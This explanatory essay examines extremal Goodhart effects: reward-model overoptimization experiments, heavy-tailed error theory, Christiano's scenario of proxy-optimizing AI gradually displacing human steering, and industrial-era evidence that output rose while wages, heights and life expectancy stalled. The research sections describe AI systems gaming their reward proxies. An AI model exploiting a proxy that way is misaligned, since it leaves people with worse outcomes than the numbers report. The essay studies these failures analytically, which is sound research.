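# Extremal Goodhart in the Economy: Do GDP, Engagement and Satisfaction Still Track Human Welfare When AI Pushes Society Beyond Past Experience?

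## What is extremal Goodhart, and how could it apply to an economy?

Extremal Goodhart happens when a measure stops tracking what people care about because optimization has moved the world outside the conditions in which they had seen the two move together. The name comes from Goodhart's law, a saying in economics about statistics that officials use to guide policy. A wind gauge can fail in this way. Its reading is a good guide to how much damage a wind will do within the range of speeds it was designed for. In stronger winds the reading may be too low, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The reading then no longer predicts damage as it did before, and a long record of accurate readings on ordinary days would not reveal the problem.

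Economies depend on measures of the same kind. Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year, stands in for prosperity. Time spent on an app stands in for its value to users, and answers to a survey question about satisfaction stand in for how well people's lives are going. Each measure has tracked human welfare at least loosely in the conditions researchers have studied. Advanced AI could change how people produce, consume and persuade one another well beyond anything in the data behind these measures, and the measures might then track welfare less closely or not at all.

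### Goodhart's law and its variants

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of universities, as Braganza (2022) notes in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*.

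A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something harder to measure, which is called the proxy's target. (Strathern uses "target" for the number itself, once people aim at it.) Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes several kinds of proxy. Some cover only part of what matters, some cover all of it but weigh the parts too simply, and some measure a different thing that happens to move with the target. GDP fits more than one of these kinds. It counts some of the things that make life better, such as food and housing, and omits others, such as friendship and political freedom, which have often accompanied higher output without being part of it.

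Manheim and Garrabrant, extending an earlier classification by Garrabrant, separate four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link to the target:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the target plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest proxy values also picks lucky noise and gets less of the target than the number suggests.
- Extremal: selection on the proxy leads into a region where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds.
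- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a path that does not run through the target, like a teacher who alters grades and leaves the pupils no wiser.
- Adversarial: someone with other goals exploits the choice of proxy. The standard story, possibly a legend, has people in colonial India breeding cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

Extremal Goodhart comes in two forms. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, the analyst has learned a simplified relationship that is roughly right where the data lie. A curve can look like a straight line over a short stretch, because the terms that bend it are small there; further out those terms dominate. In the other form, a change in regime, the analyst may have learned the relationship perfectly, and the world itself works differently past some boundary. With M for the proxy and G for the target, their simplest model is

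G = M + x when M is at most a, and G = M + y when M is greater than a.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 10, x is 0 and y is −8. Below the boundary, the target G rises one for one with the proxy M, but raising M from 10 to 12 lowers G from 10 to 4. Even careful analysis of data from below the boundary could not have revealed this drop.

Manheim and Garrabrant argue that a proxy may stop tracking its goal at extreme values because worlds with such values may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people observed the relationship. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, yet Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. His height came from a pituitary disorder that had other effects on his body, not from the usual causes of height in professional players. Extreme values often have unusual causes like this, and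 few such cases occur naturally, so a strong correlation in past data is compatible with almost any outcome at the extreme.

Optimization pressure is how strongly and selectively a system searches for actions that raise a proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant picture it as a regulator who permits only states of the world where the proxy reaches a threshold. A low threshold excludes few states, but as the regulator raises it, the remaining states become fewer and more unusual. Neth and others have worked out formal conditions under which such pressure first helps and then harms the target, which is what the proxy is meant to measure.

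The validated range of a proxy is the set of conditions in which someone has checked it against its target. This range has more than one dimension, so an economy could have a familiar income per head and still lie outside the validated range of GDP, for example if machines did nearly all the work and a handful of people owned them.

### Welfare

Checking a proxy for welfare requires some idea of what welfare is. Welfare means how well people's lives go for them, and philosophers commonly sort theories of it into three families. On experiential accounts, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it. On preference accounts, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, though usually only informed and considered wants count. On objective-list accounts, certain goods, such as health, knowledge, friendship and freedom, improve a life even if the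 person doesn't enjoy them much or ask for them.

For most comparisons economists have made, the choice among the three accounts of welfare matters little. A country that escapes famine, for example, does better on all of them. But the accounts could diverge in stranger conditions. An artificial companion might be so agreeable that its user feels content all day, yet gradually loses every friend and would on reflection prefer not to live that way. This is a gain on the experiential account, at least while the contentment lasts, but mostly a loss on the other two. People may have observed the agreement among accounts only in ordinary conditions.

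The argument about proxies does not require choosing between these accounts of welfare. Neth lets "true utility" stand for whatever complex value one cares about. But the choice does affect which proxies look safe. A survey of momentary happiness is a close proxy for welfare on an experiential account but a much more distant one on an objective-list account.

### From one optimizer to a society

Nobody pushes GDP the way the single regulator described so far pushes one number. A statistical office calculates it from the decisions of millions of firms and households, who rarely think about it. But firms do seek profit, some seek engagement (the time and attention users give to a product), and governments look for policies that raise growth. So there is real pressure, but it is spread across many actors with different proxies.

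Braganza describes how scattered pressure can add up. He treats markets as competitive systems whose supposed purpose is people's subjective and objective well-being, with income, profit and GDP as the proxies. Companies with profitable practices grow and others copy them, while less profitable companies disappear. Practices that raise the proxy therefore spread even if nobody chose them for that reason. He builds on a model of science by Smaldino and McElreath, in which researchers who publish more pass on their methods more often. Careless methods come to dominate, even though no researcher in the model changes methods in response to incentives.

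When this worry concerns a single company, economists usually answer that a firm that rewards its staff for the wrong thing will lose business to one that rewards them for the right thing. Braganza doubts that this answer applies to whole societies, because it is unclear what larger competition would eliminate a society with bad proxies. This seems right, although countries do compete, partly on output and military strength, which are themselves proxies or means.

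In Braganza's simulation, the agents care about the shared goal as well as about winning, and this motivation stops the drift towards pure proxy-chasing partway. Where it stops depends mainly on how good the proxy is and how much the agents care about the goal. The resulting state persists even though everyone in it knows that the system serves the goal poorly, a condition Braganza calls lock-in. A simulation with around a hundred agents can't show how strongly this motivation limits proxy-chasing in an actual economy. But the limit depends on people who care about more than the proxy, so it would probably weaken if firms handed those people's decisions to software trained on the proxy. This concern is close to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

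AI would also strengthen the search. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, and they single out AI for that reason. In *The sterile society*, Yong, Groome and Tan (2026) point out that medieval merchants wanted profit as much as anyone, but slow news and crude tools limited how quickly they could find and exploit opportunities. Recommendation algorithms and language models remove much of that friction, and the results of one round of optimization, such as which posts drew the most clicks, feed the next. Yong and colleagues call such systems "hyperselection engines". Theirs is a perspective article without new data, and many of its examples, from football tactics to the sameness of city centres, concern uniformity more than welfare. The mechanism is plausible for engagement, where the software receives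 the proxy directly as feedback within seconds. It is less direct for GDP, which no recommendation system is designed to raise.

### Christiano's argument

*What failure looks like*, a March 2019 post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the best-known statement of the idea that AI could cause measurable goals to displace what people want across a whole society. His first example is a voter named Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for actions that will win his vote. Trial and error cannot help Bob work out whether he ought to vote for Alice, given the society he would like to live in, because no quick measurement shows whether an attempt succeeded. Christiano draws similar contrasts between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising someone's reported life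 satisfaction and helping them live a good life.

The measurable half of each pair is already easier to pursue. Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap because it allows a search through enormous numbers of possible strategies, which adds to institutions' existing tendency to favour what they can count. Human deliberation about the future still steers society today, but it would have less and less influence as reasoning shaped by trial and error outgrew it. People would build proxies for what they care about, such as profit as a measure of the value a company gives its customers, and over time the proxies would diverge from their targets. He expects people to patch the proxies for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for them to see what needs patching.

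Much of the argument depends on that last step, and there is some reason to doubt it, because people have usually noticed when an optimizer produces nonsense. George Dantzig, who invented a famous method for solving optimization problems in the 1940s, once used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, got 200 bouillon cubes a day on the next attempt, and eventually gave up the project. But his computer only made suggestions, which he could read and refuse, and 500 gallons of vinegar is easy to recognize as a mistake. A feed that makes its users slightly more irritable each month acts on them directly, and no single day's output looks absurd.

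Christiano did not present the scenario as the most likely future. In the discussion under the post (paulfchristiano, 2019), he said his median expectation was that people will solve "intent alignment", roughly the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their users want, well enough to avoid catastrophe. He added that the period in which society loses its ability to steer might look quite brief to an onlooker. Carl Shulman objected that the middle of the story is unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to undo problems such as the manipulation that comes from maximizing clicks, while people without it would soon lose control altogether. If Shulman is right, a long era in which the numbers look good while people's lives get worse is less likely than either a repair or a worse outcome. But his objection assumes that people can tell that something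 needs repair, which requires measures that still work.

### Two routes out of the validated range

An economy can leave the conditions in which people checked its measures against welfare in two ways. First, someone can optimize the measure itself. A company might let an AI system redesign its product to increase hours of use, and the system might find designs unlike any that existed when hours of use were a fair sign of value. Second, technology can change much of the economy at once. AI might make many services nearly free, replace most paid work and alter what people do all day, even if nobody is trying to raise GDP. Nobody would have compared GDP with welfare in such an economy before.

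One can fairly object that only the optimization route is Goodhart's law. If technology carries an economy out of the tested range, the error is ordinary extrapolation, like applying a children's growth chart to adults. Goodhart's own wording requires pressure for control purposes, and Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes the relationship between proxy and goal to collapse, although they also liken the extremal kind to what statisticians call out-of-sample prediction. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, similarly objects to calling the regressional variant Goodhart, because if seven-foot basketball players are still better on average than shorter ones, height is as good a measure as it ever was, though it was never perfect.

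The objection is correct about the definition, and extremal Goodhart in the strict sense covers only the optimization route. Both routes still matter for whether GDP, engagement and satisfaction will keep tracking welfare, because a government that relies on a broken measure makes the same bad decisions whichever route broke it. The routes also overlap. Firms develop much of the new technology to make a profit, and a government that keeps pursuing growth after technology has weakened GDP's link to welfare is optimizing a bad proxy.

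Optimization and technological change lead to different errors. A search for high values of a proxy tends to find cases where the proxy overstates the target, so the errors from optimization are mostly overstatements. Technological change has no such bias and could just as well make a measure too low, as when something people used to buy becomes free and drops out of GDP. When optimization is the cause, economists who study incentives have a standard prescription, which Braganza reports: the worse the measure, the weaker the rewards that should depend on it. Weaker rewards don't fix a measure that technological change has made inaccurate. Someone has to compare it with people's lives again under the new conditions.

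## Why can a measure that worked fail when it is pushed harder?

A measure can have an excellent record because the harm that comes with it is too small to notice at ordinary levels. Suppose, as an invented example, that welfare W depends on a proxy X in this way:

W = X − X²/200

Suppose welfare is W = X − X²/200, where X is the measure, and statisticians have only observed X between 0 and 10. In that range, the simple rule W = X overstates welfare by at most 0.5, or 5 per cent of X. Raising X from 10 to 50 would still make society much better off, increasing W from 9.5 to 37.5, though the gain is smaller than the rule implies. Welfare peaks at 50 when X is 100, then falls as X rises further, returning to 0 at X = 200 and becoming negative beyond that.

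### What past data can show

Suppose each measurement of welfare includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst who fits a straight line to many observations spread evenly between 0 and 10 will get roughly W = 0.08 + 0.95X. Within that range the line is never more than about 0.08 from the true curve, which is much less than the typical random error. With 50 observations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the coefficient on X² would extend about 0.037 either side of the estimate, while the true coefficient is only −0.005. Data like these can't show whether the true relationship is straight, bends down or bends up.

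Enough data could reveal the bend. With about 3,000 observations, the analyst would have a roughly even chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A country that measured welfare once a year would need 3,000 years to collect that many, though it could pool its data with other countries. But detecting the bend would not locate the peak. Even if the estimate were exactly right, its margin of error would allow a peak anywhere from about X = 50 to beyond X = 2,000. This calculation also assumes that the curve stays quadratic above X = 10, with no change in regime.

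### Noise that disappoints but does no harm

Random error alone, the regressional case, has a milder effect. Let G be the true value of an option, such as a policy, and M = G + error its measured value. Suppose that G and the error are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions around zero with equal variance. On average, half of a high M is then true value and half is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that expected G rises with M at the rate Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(error)), which is one half here.

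Someone who picks an option with M = 6 should therefore expect G = 3, which is lower than M but still better than the average of G = 1 at M = 2. In this case, harder selection never lowers the expected G. Because the rate is the same at every level of M, past data are enough to correct for the shortfall. The quadratic example involves no luck, and no correction learned between 0 and 10 would work at 200.

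### Heavy-tailed errors

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the reassuring result for normal noise depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become less likely. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9. An extremely high M is therefore much better explained by a good option with a slightly smaller error than by a poor option with a slightly larger one. Under a power law, the probability shrinks far more slowly. For one of the power laws plotted in the paper, an error of 10 is only about 1.4 times less likely than an error of 9. This ratio gets even closer to 1 for larger errors, so an extremely high M gives almost no information about G.

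For a goal with an upper limit, their results and those of Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give three patterns as selection on M becomes stricter:

- With normal errors, expected G keeps rising towards its maximum.
- With exponential errors, which have a somewhat thicker tail, expected G rises and then levels off. Further selection is useless, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart.
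- With power-law errors, expected G rises and then falls back to the average of all options. Further selection is harmful, and they call this strong Goodhart.

If the goal G also follows a power law and has a thicker tail than the error, M tracks G very well among the top options.

A high correlation between a measure (M) and the goal (G) gives little protection when the measure's errors follow a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14 per cent by M may already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. This is a rough rule, and in another of their examples the harm began only under far stricter selection.

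### Errors that depend on the goal

All three patterns assume that the error is independent of the goal. Independence limits the damage in the power-law case, because expected G never drops below the average of all options. Without it, expected G can fall without limit as M rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of G, because the errors have the heaviest tails for the worst options.

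Heavy tails aren't even necessary. Gui and colleagues prove that if normal errors vary most among bad options, selecting for M can end up worse than choosing at random. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives an estimate of when such trouble starts. In its setting, someone picks the highest-scoring of n answers to a question, and wrong answers score lower on average but with a wider spread. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at around

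n = exp(D²/(2S²)),

where D is the difference between the two average scores and S the difference between their standard deviations. With D = 1 and S = 0.5, this happens at about 7 answers. With S = 0.25, it takes about 3,000, so a modest difference in spread could go unnoticed for a long time.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines cases where the error is correlated with the goal. If both are normally distributed, with variance a for the goal G, variance b for the error and covariance c, expected G changes with the measure M at the rate (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This rate is always positive when G varies more than the error, a result the paper calls benign. But if the error varies more and tends to be high where G is low, the rate can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, expected G falls by a quarter of a unit for each extra unit of M. In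 a heavy-tailed case where large errors go with low values of G, expected G falls towards its minimum as M rises, and falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. So a thick tail is a warning sign, but how the error depends on the goal can matter more.

An economy probably violates independence. The quadratic example violates it completely, because the gap between the proxy and welfare, X²/200, depends only on X. In real economies, some activities raise output because something has gone wrong, as when people pay to repair damage that other production caused.

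The theorems also assume a fixed set of options, but firms with AI would invent new ones, and the measure's errors on these might be unlike any in the past. The people whose satisfaction a firm measures may change as well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the measure of satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction correlated at 0.8. Yet the version with the highest measured satisfaction scored only 986 on true satisfaction, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang stress that this is a toy model with invented numbers.

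They suspect that this kind of feedback produces heavy tails, and they cite work that finds heavy tails in economics. But heavy-tailed market swings, for example, are not the same as a heavy-tailed gap between GDP and welfare. Estimating the tail of that gap would require data on welfare at extreme values of GDP.

### The reward-model experiments

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known experiment on pushing a proxy too far. They studied reward models, which are programs that learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use these models' scores as a proxy for human approval when they train chatbots. Asking people to judge every step would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models,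 with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. The researchers then optimized a language model for high proxy scores, using either best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, or reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose, peaked and then fell. These curves fit the gold scores well:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
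- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. The constant α captures the early benefit of optimization and β the later decline. With α = 1 and β = 1/200, the best-of-n curve has the same shape as the welfare example, although d measures distance moved and X is the proxy itself. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the problem.

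Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This gives some hope of forecasting such a decline, but the extrapolation extended d by only about 30 per cent, and they had gold scores to fit the formula to.

They expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the downturn. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, for example, a proxy model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They also argue that normal noise alone would not produce a downturn. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against alternatives such as heavy-tailed or goal-dependent errors, which could produce a similar curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found that the scores of two reward models were consistent with light tails, which counts somewhat against the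 heavy-tail explanation. The paper adds that, in practice, errors do not seem to be independent of the goal. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise notes that common reward models often look light-tailed on prompts similar to those they were trained on, but this does not show how large the errors are on unfamiliar prompts.

### Later results on over-optimization

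Research since 2022 has found over-optimization in some other settings but not all. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it in several training methods and in best-of-n selection. The survey also reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last.

More data also brings diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. They report the peak scores but not the size of any later decline, and they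 too used no human raters.

Other results show that a decline is not inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection becomes stricter: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case in which a wrong proxy does no harm, because every score is too high by the same amount and the answers are still ranked correctly.

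Gui and colleagues looked for declines in public data, using 65 pairings of a task and a reward model. The tasks had checkable answers, so they did not need a gold model. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. This limits how far the 2022 result generalizes, though each question had only 32 answers to choose from, a much weaker search than one over 60,000.

A further experiment by Gui and colleagues fits the extremal explanation better than the original one did. They gave a reward model answers to mathematics problems without the questions. Accuracy peaked when the model chose among 4 answers and was about 6 percentage points lower when it chose among 256. Accuracy did not clearly drop when the model saw the questions, or when the researchers masked the questions but kept the usual format. The failure therefore seems to have come more from the unfamiliar format than from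 the missing information. But this happened with one reward model on one set of problems, and accuracy did not drop in the same way on a second set.

The risk also depends on how capable the optimizer is. In the quadratic example, a society that cannot raise X above 100 never reaches the harmful region. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a very capable system pursuing a fixed goal defined by outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Their result depends on the goal staying fixed, and a society can revise its goals if it sees the damage in time.

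### An economy has no gold score

Laboratory researchers can see a decline because they plot the gold score alongside the proxy. Even the gold score is a substitute, and Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the gap between their labels and what people want. Economies have no agreed gold score. Health statistics, surveys and people's own accounts of their lives provide some evidence, but these too have been checked only under past conditions.

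This makes it hard to know when to stop. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate a proxy's breaking point in advance. Gui and colleagues partly overcome this for language models by checking whether the highest-scoring answers are correct, using the results to cap n, the number of answers generated, and confirming on separate data that the cap helps. But they also prove that testing a finite set of answers cannot rule out a decline with a larger set. In one of their simulations, theory guaranteed an eventual decline, yet none appeared with up to 512 answers.

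A developer can also throw away a bad answer and return to a smaller n, but people have to live in an economy while they find out whether it has gone too far. In the quadratic example, welfare is 37.5 at both X = 50 and X = 150, so statisticians who could observe only X would report that X had tripled even though welfare was no higher.

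## Has output ever risen while people's lives got worse?

Output has risen while some people's lives got worse, most clearly in the early decades of industrialization. Welfare can't be measured directly, but for this period historians can compare output with wages, heights and ages at death. British wages grew more slowly than output, Americans grew shorter while their average income rose, and life expectancy in England and Wales stopped improving for about 50 years. Researchers still dispute how large these effects were and what caused them.

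### British wages

Allen (2009), *Engels' pause*, estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while average real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Workers got little of the gain, but on average they did not become poorer. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

Allen explains the pause and the recovery with one mechanism. New technology, such as mechanical spinning and the steam engine, raised demand for capital, including factories and the houses and streets of growing towns. Firms could not easily substitute between capital and labour. Allen estimates an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2 in 1810, so if wages rose by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital, firms would use only about 2 per cent more capital per worker. Capital was therefore scarce,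 and its annual return rose from near 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the mid-nineteenth.

Workers on average saved nothing, while owners of capital saved about a fifth of their profits, so higher profits paid for more investment. By mid-century the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and wages then rose along with productivity. Allen set his model's parameters from the shares of national income that went to workers, landowners and owners of capital in 1770 and 1860. He used no such data for the years between, yet the model reproduced the timing of the pause. This is good evidence for the mechanism if the wage and output estimates are right.

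Newer estimates show a smaller gap between growth in output and growth in earnings. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) uses annual GDP figures that were not available to Allen, which show that output per worker rose by 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real earnings rose by about 21 per cent. The table gives annual growth in per cent. Allen's first period begins in 1760 and Crafts's in 1770.

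| Period | Output per worker, Allen | Real wages, Allen | Output per worker, Crafts | Real earnings, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.01 |

Crafts also mentions two other wage series, which he does not prefer, with gains of 35 and 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840. The first would leave almost no gap and the second would reverse it. But in his own figures, real earnings rose by only about 2 per cent between 1790 and 1820, while output per worker rose by 11 per cent.

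Crafts also disagrees with Allen about who received the gains. The prices of British manufactures such as cotton cloth were falling quickly, so what workers produced became cheaper relative to what they bought. Measured against the prices of what they produced, workers' wages roughly kept pace with output after 1800. Their share of national income was about 56 per cent in 1800 and 59 per cent in 1840. Profits took a growing share, but mostly at the expense of landowners. GDP can therefore grow faster than workers' living standards even when workers' share of it holds steady, because statisticians adjust GDP for the prices of everything the country produces, not for the prices of what workers buy.

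Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, attribute stagnant wages to population growth. Their simplest model of the wage is

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α,

where A is productivity, Z the fixed amount of land, L the number of workers and α the importance of land in production. More workers on the same land lower the wage unless productivity rises enough to make up for it. One of their estimates of α comes from the Black Death, which killed much of the population and was followed by higher wages. They find that productivity grew by only about 2 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1800, too slowly to raise wages once the population was growing fast. It grew by about 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860.

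The dates complicate the comparison with Allen. This study uses the wages of unskilled building workers, which stagnated in the eighteenth century and rose sharply after 1800, just when Allen's series goes flat. The two explanations also overlap. When Allen removes population growth from his simulation, the pause disappears, because the country no longer has to provide capital for so many additional workers. He points out that the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising. Bouscasse and colleagues can account for this because land mattered much less by then in their fuller model.

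Some workers fared much worse than the averages suggest. The mechanization of spinning at first helped handloom weavers, whose pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. The power loom then destroyed their trade, and by 1830 their pay had fallen back to 75 pence. Crafts reports that their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Some of the growth in output may also have come from people working more. Allen notes Voth's argument that the working year lengthened in this period, but does not adjust his figures for it.

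### American heights

Adult height depends partly on food and illness in childhood, so historians use it to measure health where they have no medical data. *Clarifications of a Puzzle* (Komlos and A'Hearn, 2019) reports that average income in the United States grew by 60 per cent between 1820 and 1860. Yet military records suggest that American men born around 1860 were about an inch and a quarter shorter than those born around 1830. Researchers call this decline the Antebellum (pre-Civil War) Puzzle because they had expected height to rise with income.

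The records cover only men who joined the army, and most of them volunteered. Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2015), in *Sample-selection biases and the "industrialization puzzle"*, argue that this could make heights appear to decline when they had not. Taller men tend to earn more. If civilian jobs improved as the economy grew, fewer tall men would enlist, and the average soldier would become shorter even if the average American did not. In a review of more than 150 studies, they found declining heights mainly in samples that did not represent the population. They also devised a test for such selection, applied it to four samples, and considered the results compelling evidence of it.

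Their test can reveal a bias but cannot remove it. *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States* (Zimran, 2018) estimated the size of the bias. The study linked white soldiers born between 1832 and 1860 to their childhood census records and compared them with a random sample of the population. It then estimated each man's chance of enlisting and used this to correct the heights for differences between soldiers and other men, including those the census did not record.

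Such a correction needs something that affects enlistment but not height. Zimran used Abraham Lincoln's 1860 vote share in a man's home county as a sign of local political feeling. The correction reduced the estimated decline from 1.29 to 0.64 inches (about 1.6 centimetres), and both the reduction and the remaining decline were statistically significant. Much of the bias came from combining wartime and peacetime recruits. Men born after 1846 were too young for the Civil War, so their heights come from the peacetime army, which offered worse conditions and attracted shorter recruits.

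Bodenhorn and colleagues were therefore right that selection distorted the trend, and about half of the apparent decline in height was probably an artefact. The other half is less certain than the significance test suggests, because it depends on Lincoln's vote share being unrelated to height after controlling for the other recorded differences between men. Counties that voted for Lincoln could have differed in diet or disease in ways the census did not record.

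Komlos and A'Hearn, who had both published earlier evidence of the decline, defend it more fully. They agree that the Union Army recruited shorter men as the war went on, but this can be allowed for by comparing men who enlisted in the same year. In all but one enlistment year, men born later were shorter, by roughly a quarter to four-fifths of an inch. They also found no statistically significant sign that selection differed between birth years within an enlistment year. But the men in this test were aged 23 to 30 when they enlisted, so they were born between about 1831 and 1842. The test therefore provides no evidence about men born after 1846, for whom Zimran found the larger bias.

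Evidence about food does not depend on who joined the army. Komlos and A'Hearn cite an estimate that calorie production per person fell by 11 per cent between 1840 and 1850, and protein production per person by 18 per cent. Food prices more than doubled relative to other goods in the decades before the Civil War, and wages bought about 13 per cent less farm produce than in the late 1820s. Wealthy Americans, who could afford the higher prices, did not become shorter. The food evidence makes a real fall in average height likely, though probably a smaller one than the raw records suggest.

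Whether shorter bodies meant lower welfare depends partly on how welfare is defined. A family that bought less meat and more cloth as cloth became relatively cheap might have judged itself better off, though the children whose growth suffered had no say in the choice. If welfare includes health as a good in itself, the family's loss of health must be weighed against its gain in cloth.

### Life expectancy in industrial towns

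*Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport 2020) estimates that life expectancy at birth in 1838–44 was 27 years in Liverpool and 28 in Manchester, and averaged 33 across seven large English towns. It was this low mostly because so many children died. Of every 1,000 children in Liverpool who reached their first birthday, about 300 died before their fifth, compared with 74 in the districts around Odiham in Hampshire.

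These figures show that towns were deadly, but not that industry made them so. In the middle of the eighteenth century, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies born in London died within a year, compared with 236 in Liverpool in 1838–44. National life expectancy rose between about 1760 and 1820, even though towns were growing quickly. It then stagnated until the 1870s, even as output per worker rose by about 42 per cent between 1820 and 1860, on Crafts's figures.

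Part of the stagnation may have come from people moving from healthier villages to less healthy towns, which can stall the national average even if conditions in both stay the same. Those who moved still faced a higher risk of death. GDP included the higher wages that may have drawn them there but did not subtract that risk.

It is harder to establish whether the towns themselves became deadlier. Szreter and Mooney (2020), in *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends. A Reply to Romola Davenport*, defend their 1998 analysis, which found that mortality worsened sharply in fast-growing industrial towns in the 1830s and 1840s. They had estimated life expectancy in those decades at 29 to 30 years in large towns, and at about 25 or 26 in Liverpool and Manchester.

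Davenport objects that their Liverpool figure came from a single year's deaths, that their Manchester figure covered only the most urban parts of the district, and that their evidence for a fall after the 1820s came only from Glasgow. In her own data, the seven-town average stayed at 33 years from 1838 to 1870. She finds that more children aged one to four died from the 1830s onwards, but in villages and market towns as well as industrial ones. In eight parishes, most of them rural or small towns, an average of 76 in 1,000 children died at these ages in 1825–37, compared with 96 in the districts around those parishes in 1838–44.

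Davenport attributes much of this rise to a more virulent form of scarlet fever. Szreter and Mooney reply that scarlet fever became a major killer at least a decade too late to explain the trend in towns. In her rejoinder, *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*, Davenport presents new evidence that the disease was already a major cause of child deaths by the late 1830s. She also finds no dramatic fall in urban life expectancy, even with Szreter and Mooney's method.

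In one set of Manchester burial records for 1830–44, scarlet fever caused about 7 per cent of deaths at ages one to four. That share is large enough to have contributed to a rise in mortality, but far too small to explain why Manchester was so much deadlier than the countryside. The evidence for a sudden collapse in urban life expectancy is thin because no comparable figures exist for large English towns before 1838. There is much stronger evidence that output grew for decades without any lasting gain in life expectancy.

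### How long the break lasted and what ended it

For many people, the break between output and welfare lasted most of a lifetime. Allen estimates that wages were flat for about 30 years and lagged behind output for longer. American heights fell among people born over roughly three decades, stopped falling among those born in the 1860s, and began to recover after the 1870s. Life expectancy in England and Wales stagnated for about 50 years.

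If Allen is right, growth itself eventually raised workers' wages, because profits paid for the capital that made higher pay possible. Growth also helped Americans' average height recover. Komlos and A'Hearn point to mechanical reapers and threshers, higher milk yields and refrigerated railway cars, which made food cheaper and easier to transport. They also mention slower population growth and better sewers and water supplies.

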